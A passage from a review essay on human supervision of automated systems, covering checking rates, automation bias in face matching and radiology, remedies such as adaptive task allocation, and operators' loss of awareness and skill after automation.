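| 4 times as high | 18 | 3.3 minutes | 61% |
| 25 times as high | 37 | 1.6 minutes | 100% |

In the first row, a researcher who allowed two minutes for a response would record that the operator missed two thirds of the failures, even though the operator had divided the looks perfectly. Splitting the looks equally between the displays would catch every failure within two minutes but increase the total delay from 6.6 to 11 minutes an hour. In the last row, the same ten looks an hour would be far too few. Whether that rate is complacent depends only on how much harm a delay does.

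The best rate of checking also falls as the machine becomes more reliable. If the automated process failed once in 50 hours and delays on the two displays were equally harmful, the operator should look at it about once every 18 minutes and would notice only 11% of its failures within two minutes, down from 33%. But the number of failures noticed late would fall from about 13 to about 2 in every 100 hours. An employer who tracks only the detection rate could therefore mistake an improvement in safety for negligence.

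Moray and Inagaki are right about what experiments prove, and their objection applies to the 1993 study. Participants whose routine varied in reliability had the same amount of other work and still detected far more failures, so the other participants could have checked more. Whether they should have depends on how much the extra checking would have worsened their tracking and fuel management, and on how the experimenters had told them to weigh the tasks.

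But the objection does not show that operators check as often as they should. To work out the right rate, an operator needs to know how often the system fails and how much harm a delay would do, and usually knows neither. Operators who estimate the failure rate from the failures they noticed will estimate too low if they miss many of them, and will then check too little even if they do everything else right. The objection therefore narrows the claim about the loop, but the loop can still lead a reasonable person to check at the wrong rate.

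In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) responded to the demand for a standard. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and could open readings to verify each diagnosis. The researchers compared the information participants looked at with the information needed to verify the aid's advice, and found that participants checked too little. This is a better measure than missed failures because it does not depend on whether the aid happened to be wrong. It is also strict, because fully verifying every diagnosis reduces the benefit of having the aid, and an operator might be right to check less when the aid is very good and the fault is minor.

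People can also intervene too much. Rieger and Manzey (2020), who studied a luggage screening task, note that people working with an automated aid often perform worse than the aid would be expected to alone. They must be replacing some of the aid's correct answers with wrong ones, because someone who accepted every answer, including the wrong ones, would do exactly as well as the aid.

When a machine is very reliable, a reviewer can cancel the benefit of checking by wrongly overruling even a small share of its correct decisions. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 70 of them but wrongly overrules 1% of the other 9,900 decisions. The reviewer removes 70 errors and adds 99, leaving 129. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the review makes the results worse. The review is still worthwhile if the machine's errors are much worse than the reviewer's,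 as a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary bag search.

High reliability does not always make people compliant. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a fraud detection task and an aid that highlighted important sources of information. They told separate groups that the aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or told them nothing about its reliability. Only people who believed that it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. This suggests that many people will keep making up their own minds if they know that the machine is sometimes wrong, though the groups were small and being told a number is different from watching a machine succeed for months. The result also doesn't show how well people judge for themselves when the machine gives them a definite verdict.

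### Minds that wander anyway

If trust causes operators to withdraw attention, their minds should wander more when the machine is more reliable. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested this prediction in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of cases on one day and 7% on another. About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about what they had been thinking when it appeared, how much they trusted the system and how demanding they found the work.

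Participants trusted the reliable autopilot more and found it less demanding to supervise, but there was no detectable difference in how often they thought about unrelated things. Across both conditions, such thoughts rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes of a 50-minute session to 47% in the last ten. Participants had smaller pupils and reported less mental effort when their minds were wandering, which Gouraud and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were less engaged with the task.

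Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability. Even the more reliable autopilot made five mistakes in 67 manoeuvres, and participants had to acknowledge each manoeuvre twice with a click, so they were never idle for long. The result is also consistent with the earlier experiments, because participants had no other task, and Parasuraman and colleagues had found that reliability made no difference when monitoring was the only task. Reliability may affect how people divide their attention between tasks, while boredom makes their minds wander however reliable the machine is.

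Attention can also decline because the operator has not had to act for a while. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people watch a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes. Participants had to notice when the autopilot made a significant change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and judge whether the change followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Short waits were much more common than long ones, so that the chance of a change stayed roughly the same however long a participant had waited.

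Participants responded more slowly after long waits. They explored the display less both after long waits and as the session went on, but other eye measures, including blinks and how wide the eyes were open, differed between the two situations. Ficarella and colleagues conclude that disengaging from a task and becoming less vigilant are separate states. If so, a rest break may help someone who has been watching for an hour, but may not help someone who has disengaged after a minute with nothing to do.

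The experiment did not vary the autopilot's reliability, so differences in reliability cannot explain the slower responses. Participants gave no answer in about 10% of trials. These would be the most important trials for someone supervising a machine that rarely fails, but the researchers left them out of the analysis, so the experiment provides little evidence about outright misses.

### Getting people to check more

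The obvious way to correct people's trust in a machine is to let them see it fail, preferably in training. Bahner and colleagues did this with half of their participants and told the others only that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Warning people that a machine can fail seems to influence what they do less than letting them see it fail. The result is also some evidence that the first-failure effect comes partly from inexperience, and that an employer can arrange for the first failure to happen in training, where it does no harm.

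The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people on a simulated process plant and tested them a week later. During training, the automatic system worked perfectly for some participants, missed faults for some and misdiagnosed them for others. The training left the groups with different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared during the three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to make mistakes when the system gave them a false diagnosis. Training on one type of failure may not prepare people for another, much as inserting one kind of target into a visual search did little to help people find other kinds.

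Practice at doing the job by hand does not seem to help people monitor automation. Sharma and Singh gave people additional manual training on a flight simulation and found that it did not improve their monitoring. Manual practice may still preserve the skills operators need to take over, but they do not learn from it how the machine fails.

Variable reliability helped in the 1993 experiment, but using it as a remedy would mean deliberately making the machine worse. The trade might have been worthwhile in that experiment. A routine that alternates equally between the two settings misses about 28% of malfunctions, and if people catch four fifths of those, about 6% get past both. A routine that stays at the high setting misses 12.5%, and if people catch a third of those, about 8% get past both. But if a machine fails only once in 10,000 cases, at most one failure gets through in that many cases,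 even if the operator catches nothing. If an employer let the machine fail in 1% of cases to keep the operator alert, and the operator caught four fifths of those failures, 20 would get through per 10,000 cases. Simulated failures, like the fictional threats in airport X-rays, are a better way to provide variety because they don't require making the real machine less reliable.

Another approach is to hand the task back to the operator from time to time. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, traces the idea to Rouse's 1988 proposal for adaptive automation, which would keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested it in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using the same kind of flight simulation as before. In the middle of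 the second of three sessions, one group took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. A control group left the task to the automation throughout.

All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. When the automation resumed after the ten minutes of manual work, both groups with adaptive allocation detected significantly more failures than before. The manual period may have helped by giving people a rest from watching, by reminding them what a malfunction looks like, or by letting them see many malfunctions in a short time, like the bursts of frequent targets that helped Wolfe's searchers. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it followed people for less than an hour after the change. The method also requires a task that a person can still do safely by hand, so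 it cannot be used where the machine was installed because people could not do the job.

An employer might prefer to choose operators who are less prone to complacency. Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire for this purpose and gave it to 475 people online. People whose attitudes to monitoring automation showed more potential for complacency tended to say they would check a machine less often in imagined situations (r = −0.42). This correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people, and both measures are self-reports. The questionnaire would have to predict how people actually divide their attention before employers could reasonably use it for hiring.

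All of these remedies try to change the operator. An employer can also have someone else look for the errors that the operator misses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes people who watch a system's outputs in real time from people who examine its performance over days or weeks. Someone in the second role could take as long as necessary to recheck a random sample of the cases that both the machine and the operator had passed. Errors found in that sample would give operators a failure rate that did not depend on their own vigilance, which they could use to decide how often to check. But if failures are very rare, the sample has to be very large. With one undetected error in every 10,000 cases, a reviewer would have to recheck about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

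## How a machine's verdict sways the person checking it

Operators who check every case can still make mistakes, because the machine's answer may change how they judge the evidence. Automation bias means giving too much weight to a machine's verdict, or to the lack of an alarm, compared with other evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the machine raises no alarm and the person does nothing, although other evidence shows that something is wrong. For example, a radiologist might pass a visible tumour because the software marked nothing. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice although better evidence contradicts it, as when a radiologist orders a scan because the software marked a harmless shadow.

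### Pilots and their instruments

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term to studies of pilots in simulated flight. In one of these, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both errors. Varying how much pilots had to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, so their own accounts of why they trusted the automation are weak evidence.

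Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that members of the same group then tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator, giving half of them an automated aid. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. Many still followed the aid when it was wrong and the instruments contradicted it. *Automation*, a report on such research, compares people with and without an aid on the same events and concludes that the aid itself, rather than general inattentiveness, caused the omission errors. The aid was still useful, since people responded with 89% accuracy with it and 84% without it.

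Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with individuals in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report (errors of omission) and to follow directions that other information contradicted (errors of commission). Both crew members see the same alerts, so a wrong or missing alert can mislead them both. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, perhaps because a missing alert gives even a trained person nothing to question.

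### Faces with a verdict attached

An officer who reviews a face-matching algorithm's decisions on travellers rarely compares two faces without seeing the algorithm's verdict. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested how such verdicts affect the reviewer's judgement. In each of three experiments, 30 students compared 210 pairs of photographs, of which 195 showed the same person and 15 showed two people who looked alike. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". The researchers told students in the first experiment to ignore the labels, and students in the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows the share of pairs that students judged correctly.

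| Instruction | Pair | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students told to ignore the labels could not do so completely. The only statistically reliable difference in that experiment was between correct and wrong labels, with both kinds of pair combined. The drop from 69% to 61% for pairs showing different people is therefore only suggestive, especially as each student saw just three such pairs with a wrong label. The second experiment gave clearer results. When two different people looked alike, a correct label barely helped compared with "unresolved", while a wrong one lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. A border officer would see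 a wrong "same" label if the gate had accepted an impostor.

Students in the third experiment were in a position more like an officer's. Wrong labels appeared only in the last 70 pairs, after 140 pairs with none. For the first 70 pairs, students were told after each answer whether it was right. In the last 70, accuracy on pairs showing the same person was 25 points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. On pairs showing different people it was 39 points lower, but that figure is uncertain because each student saw only one such pair with a wrong label. Students in this experiment were also worse at spotting different people when they had no verdict to follow, with accuracy on "unresolved" pairs as low as 40%. The low-prevalence effect, which feedback strengthens, had probably made them more inclined to answer "same" whatever the label.

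None of these students had an officer's training or responsibility, and they saw still photographs rather than a traveller. The labels were also wrong far more often than a real gate's decisions should be. Fysh and Bindemann cite a projection by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that gates would falsely accept impostors in 0.1% of cases. The frequent errors probably made the students more sceptical than officers would be, since they rejected nearly a quarter of the correct labels in the second experiment. But officers have a stronger reason to look carefully.

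Fysh and Bindemann suspected that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should make people worse at telling the faces apart. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 343 volunteers, who rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. Volunteers wrongly accepted two different people as the same in 25% of cases when the label was "same", 17% when it was "different" and 19% when there was no label. Their ability to tell the faces apart (sensitivity, or d′) was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, a difference within the margin of error. Their criterion shifted clearly, with "same" labels making them readier to call a pair a match.

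Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. The labels had almost the same effect in both groups, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. A harder task may increase the effect. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm influenced people more when the faces were masked.

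### Following too much and too little

People who accept wrong verdicts also reject many correct ones. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 adults 78 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches, for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, well short of the 92.3% they would have reached by accepting every verdict. Time pressure made them change their answers more often, but did not detectably make them accept more of the system's errors. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

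Participants changed 1,513 wrong answers to agree with a correct verdict, and 138 correct answers to agree with a wrong one. The advice helped far more often than it hurt, mainly because it was usually right. Participants were not good at telling which verdicts to believe. When a verdict contradicted their answer, they switched about half the time if the verdict was correct and roughly 40% of the time if it was wrong.

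Other experiments have found the same shortfall. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments that Carragher and Hancock published in 2023, using an algorithm that was more than 90% accurate. Participants knew exactly how accurate it was, and most did better with its help, but on average they still did far worse than the algorithm alone. Mueller and colleagues used a real system that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs of faces, and told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs, but no participant got every pair right. Professional experience may not help much. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who used face recognition software daily did no better than students at choosing from an algorithm's list of possible matches.

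These results raise the question of whether going along with a wrong verdict is a bias. Skitka's students knew their instruments were fully reliable, so they gave the aid too much weight by any standard. Hua's participants had only their own impression of two faces they could no longer see. The published counts imply that the system was right at least 80% of the time even when it disagreed with participants who felt "definitely" sure. If both kinds of error matter equally, they should have accepted every verdict, including the wrong ones. On average they gave the system too little weight.

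These participants would have been most accurate if they had always accepted the machine's verdict, but they would then have caught none of its errors. This is awkward for an employer who wants human review to catch those errors. A reviewer helps only by knowing things the machine does not or by recognising the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

### What a second check is worth

A manager might estimate the value of human review by multiplying two miss rates, the machine's and the person's. If the machine misses 1% of targets and a person working alone misses 20%, this suggests that only 0.2% get past both. The calculation is right only if the person does as well on the cases the machine missed as on all the others. The correct formula is

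share missed by both = machine's miss rate × person's miss rate on the cases the machine missed.

A person's miss rate can be much higher than usual on cases the machine gets wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this with deliberately wrong results. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions. They worked once without AI and three times with results that they believed came from AI software but that the researchers had written. The results were wrong for 12 images, labelling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy images "abnormal". Without AI, the radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time. With the wrong label, they missed them between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented it. For the eight healthy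 images, they recommended an unnecessary CT scan 51% of the time without AI and 81 to 86% of the time with the wrong label.

The study had only five radiologists reading four images, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.7% runs from 0.4% to 16%. Correct results made the radiologists more accurate on the other images, so the study does not show that they would be better off without AI. But it illustrates how misleading the simple multiplication can be. The invented software missed 4 of 45 cancers, or 8.9%. Multiplying that by 2.7% predicts that the software and the radiologist would both miss about 2 cancers in 1,000, but using the highest miss rate measured instead of 2.7% gives 29 in 1,000.

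More experienced radiologists may resist wrong advice better, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Wrong advice can also affect what people decide to do about a case they have classified correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists followed a wrong AI estimate when deciding what to do in 19.4% of the breast imaging cases they had classified correctly. An audit of their classifications alone would have missed this.

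Machines and people can also miss the same cases without influencing each other, because some cases are hard for both. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues that shows both this shared difficulty and the influence of a detection tool on readers. Of the cancers the tool had failed to mark, readers without it found only 46%, which suggests that many were difficult, while readers with it found 21%.

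Suppose 10,000 impostors try to pass an eGate, and 1,000 of them closely resemble the owner of the passport. The gate accepts 100 of these lookalikes and 9 of the others. An officer who sees no verdict misses 60% of lookalikes and 20% of the others, or 24% of all impostors. Because almost all of the 109 impostors the gate accepts are lookalikes, this officer would miss about 62 of them, rather than the 26 expected from the overall miss rate of 24%. If seeing the verdict "same" raises both of the officer's miss rates by 21 percentage points, as a wrong label did in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, about 85 get through. The officer then catches 22% of the impostors the gate accepts, compared with 76% of all impostors when no verdict is shown.

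The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly people's errors overlap with those of the gates now in use. Mueller and colleagues compared how similar people and an algorithm judged pairs of photographs to be. Their judgments had a correlation of about 0.5 when both photographs showed the same person. The correlation was lower for photographs of different people, which matter most for catching impostors, but the study had only 16 such pairs. Algorithms also make some errors that look obvious to people, such as matching a man with a woman. Carragher and Hancock found that people with an algorithm's help did no better when its errors fell on easy pairs than when they fell on hard ones, even though a reviewer should be especially good at catching obvious errors.

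The same problem arises with a second reviewer. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of people matching faces did no better than the better member alone, or worse than if their errors had been independent. Volunteers were swayed as much by a label attributed to a person as by one attributed to a computer, so a second reviewer who sees the first one's decision is likely to lean towards it. This is another reason to keep the two judgements separate, as in the double reading of mammograms.

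### Reducing the machine's influence

Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment showed that telling people to be careful is not enough to prevent this influence. Alberdi and colleagues found that a detection tool for mammograms affected even readers who said they mistrusted it. Among the reasons they suggest is that checking the tool's false alarms takes time that readers would otherwise spend searching the rest of the image. They also suggest that readers may treat the absence of a mark as evidence of health, although the designers meant the marks only to draw attention to suspicious areas.

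One remedy is to have people judge each case before they see the verdict. They then give their first answer without knowing what the machine decided, and a manager can measure how often they would have caught its errors alone. But in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people answered first and still abandoned many correct answers after seeing the verdict. The faces had disappeared by then, so they could not look again before deciding. The experiment also had no group that saw the verdict first, so it does not show how much judging first helped. Knowing that a verdict is coming may also weaken the first judgement. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who would have called back a patient with a borderline mammogram may instead wait to see whether the tool marks it.

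A stricter version forbids people to withdraw an alarm once they have seen the verdict. Under the procedure for the mammography tool, readers who had decided to recall a patient were not supposed to change their minds just because the tool had marked nothing. This rule protects correct alarms, but it doesn't help when the reader missed the cancer in the first place.

The person and the machine can instead judge separately, and a fixed rule can combine their answers. Fysh and Bindemann cite a 2007 study in which combining human and algorithmic judgements of faces gave almost perfect results. But the method does not help with cases that are hard for both, and a person must still judge every case in full. It saves work only where the machine replaces a person. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes one such arrangement, in which AI replaces one of two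 radiologists.

The choice of rule matters a lot when targets are rare. If a traveller is stopped whenever either the person or the machine objects, every human false alarm stops an honest traveller. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students wrongly rejected 26% of genuine pairs labelled "unresolved". At that rate, an officer would stop 2,600 of every 10,000 honest travellers. A rule that gives more weight to the more accurate judge avoids this, but if the machine is much better, the person's answer will hardly ever change the outcome. Weighting people's answers by their confidence could give them more influence when they are likely to be right, provided that their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. It may become a worse guide over a long shift. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues,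 2025), 36 military personnel searched sonar images over more than 24 hours without sleep. With automatic cues, their detection accuracy held steady, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right.

Showing the machine's confidence could help people decide when to rely on it. Mueller and colleagues showed one group only the verdict and another group the verdict with a similarity score. Mismatches made up 10% of the pairs. Both groups improved equally in telling matches from mismatches. People who saw only the verdict became more likely to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches, while those who saw scores changed their answers less when the score was close to the threshold. This result is useful for settings where impostors are rare, but the system made no errors, so the experiment could not show whether scores help people catch errors. Carragher and Hancock used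 an algorithm that did make errors and found no extra benefit from showing the score.

A confidence score can also mislead people, as a verdict can. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a perpetrator with three candidates, each randomly assigned a confidence score. Participants thought the candidate with the high score looked most like the perpetrator. Scores can therefore help a reviewer only if the machine tends to give lower scores when it is wrong. Showing the score may make an impostor even harder to catch when the machine has accepted them with a high score.

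## Taking over after the machine has failed

An operator who has noticed a failure still has to work out what the process is doing, choose an action and carry it out. If an automatic controller has held the level in a heated tank steady all night and then stops working, the operator needs to know whether the level is rising or falling, how fast, and where the controller left the valves. Someone who had been adjusting the valves by hand would already know. Choosing an action takes knowledge of the plant, because closing the inlet may fix one fault and make another worse. Carrying it out takes practice. A mistake at any step affects the later ones, so an operator who misreads the level can choose the wrong action even if they then carry it out correctly.

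The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of understanding and controlling a process after a period of only watching it. It covers two kinds of loss that look alike during a failure. A fully skilled operator may have lost track of the process, but can catch up by checking the instruments for a few minutes, if there is time. Another operator may understand what is happening but no longer be good at dealing with it, and extra time helps much less. Bainbridge predicted both kinds of loss. An afternoon's experiment can show people losing track, but skills fade over months or years, so researchers have to study skill loss differently.

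### Losing track of the process

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made the system fail. They measured situation awareness, which is how well people know the current state of a process, understand what it implies and anticipate what comes next. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure, and people lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the task.

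Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who makes a decision has to collect and combine the information, while someone who watches a program decide can look at the same information without using it. This would explain why telling operators to keep their eyes on the display may not be enough. But people with better awareness do not always recover better. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared several ways of dividing a control task between person and computer. People recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them, even though their awareness tended to be higher with more automation.

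Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe a trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As designers automate more of a task, people perform better with less effort while the machine works but do worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four functions, from gathering information to acting, or took over a later one.

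Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome. They treated outcomes as tied unless they differed significantly. They calculated Kendall's τ, which is +1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are reversed.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
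|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. Only five of the nine experiments with a breakdown found worse performance at higher degrees of automation. The result for awareness just reached statistical significance, and the one for workload narrowly missed it. τ also doesn't measure the size of a loss. An extra two seconds and an extra two minutes count the same if both are statistically significant, so a designer cannot use these results to work out whether a gain in routine performance outweighs the losses.

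The meta-analysis also suggested that performance after a breakdown suffers most when the automated system chooses actions. Six experiments compared such a system with one that only supplied or analysed information, and τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because operators who make the choices themselves have a reason to keep track of what is happening. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, which is very little evidence for a design rule.

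### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three tested experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the model on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. With more automation, their situation awareness improved, their workload did not fall, and they handled failures no worse.

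Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most convincing is about how awareness was measured. Crews said how important various plant parameters were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Crews also answered at the end of each scenario, by which time they had probably worked out what had gone wrong.

Another objection is that the fault was in the plant rather than the automation. A valve in the pressure relief system did not close, while the computerised procedures kept working as intended. An aid that works should help people manage a fault in the plant, so good performance with it does not contradict the lumberjack effect. This is fair as a point about the model, but less helpful to an employer, whose operators have to deal with both kinds of fault. The distinction is also hard to draw in practice. At Buncefield the gauge failed, and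 the alarms that relied on its readings stayed silent even though they were working as designed.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. Finally, they objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the crews' own ratings, which showed more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Opinions are weaker evidence than performance, but these came from people who knew the work well. The failures also probably came as little surprise after the first, since each crew went through four scenarios and every one involved a valve stuck open.

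More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the model because they think, as the sociologist Charles Perrow did, that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind. Results from simple tasks, however many there are, may therefore not apply to complex systems. Licensed crews have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who can spot a mistake, and most participants in the meta-analysis had none of these. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also found a favourable result in a complex control setting. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation, and workload fell as automation increased in both normal and disrupted conditions, though a disruption is not necessarily a failure of the automation.

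The nuclear experiment is too small, and its measure of awareness too indirect, to refute the trade-off. But its results make it risky to assume that trained crews lose as much as students do.

### Twelve seconds

A larger experiment has since compared automation that analyses information with automation that also acts on it (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*). In it, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. They had to find pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other and change the altitude of one. For half of the students, the automation highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which were real conflicts. For the others, it resolved conflicts itself. In both groups, the automation dealt correctly with 24 of the 30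 conflicts and missed the same six.

Students whose automation acted for them resolved about as many of the conflicts it missed, but took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. This difference in time was a little under half a standard deviation. A comparison of eight crews under two conditions, as in the nuclear study, would detect an effect of that size only about one time in five.

Part of the difference may be that students with the highlighting aid needed less evidence before stepping in, since they also made more false alarms. The automation failed in a fifth of conflicts, so nobody had reason to think it infallible. The task also paused every three minutes with the aircraft still on the screen, which gave everyone a chance to catch up. An operator whose system has worked for months has neither advantage and might lose much more than 12 seconds.

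During those pauses the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on ten-point scales. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether these ratings predicted how well someone would take over a few minutes later. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75, and when they rated their fatigue one point higher, the odds fell by a factor of 1.4. When trust was one point higher, the odds rose by a factor of 1.36, perhaps because students trusted the automation more once they had learned what it would and would not catch.

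A system could in principle use such ratings to give a tired operator less to do. But the ratings have not predicted performance consistently from one experiment to the next. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with the same task and the automation that acted for people, rising trust slowed people down and workload made no difference. The new experiment reproduced neither result.

### Losing the skill

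Airline pilots are a good group for studying lasting loss of skill, because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds had wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

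The pilots mostly had trouble working out what was happening and what to do, which are the middle steps of a takeover, although people commonly expect hand-flying skills to be the ones that get rusty. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so their results show which skills were weak, not whether they had faded. Navigating without a map may always have been harder for these pilots than holding a heading.

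Hand-flying skills may also fade more than they seemed to in this small group. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study again compared different people, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why the more experienced pilots would fly less accurately unless practice matters.

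Studies that compare people's performance before and after a machine arrives are rarer. The best-known recent example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

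A fall of this size matters to patients if it is real and the AI caused it. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the centres over those six months could have contributed. Workload may have been one, since the centres recorded about 1,380 colonoscopies in the later period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The patients may also have changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without it beforehand, and losing the ability to work unaided would not by itself explain that. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, and the association remained, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.

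Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they had built up over thousands of examinations. They may instead have come to rely on a marker to draw their eyes to polyps, and searched less actively when there was none. Such a change of habit might be quick to reverse. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same doctors for some time after withdrawing the AI and compare them with doctors who had never used it.

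### Air France 447

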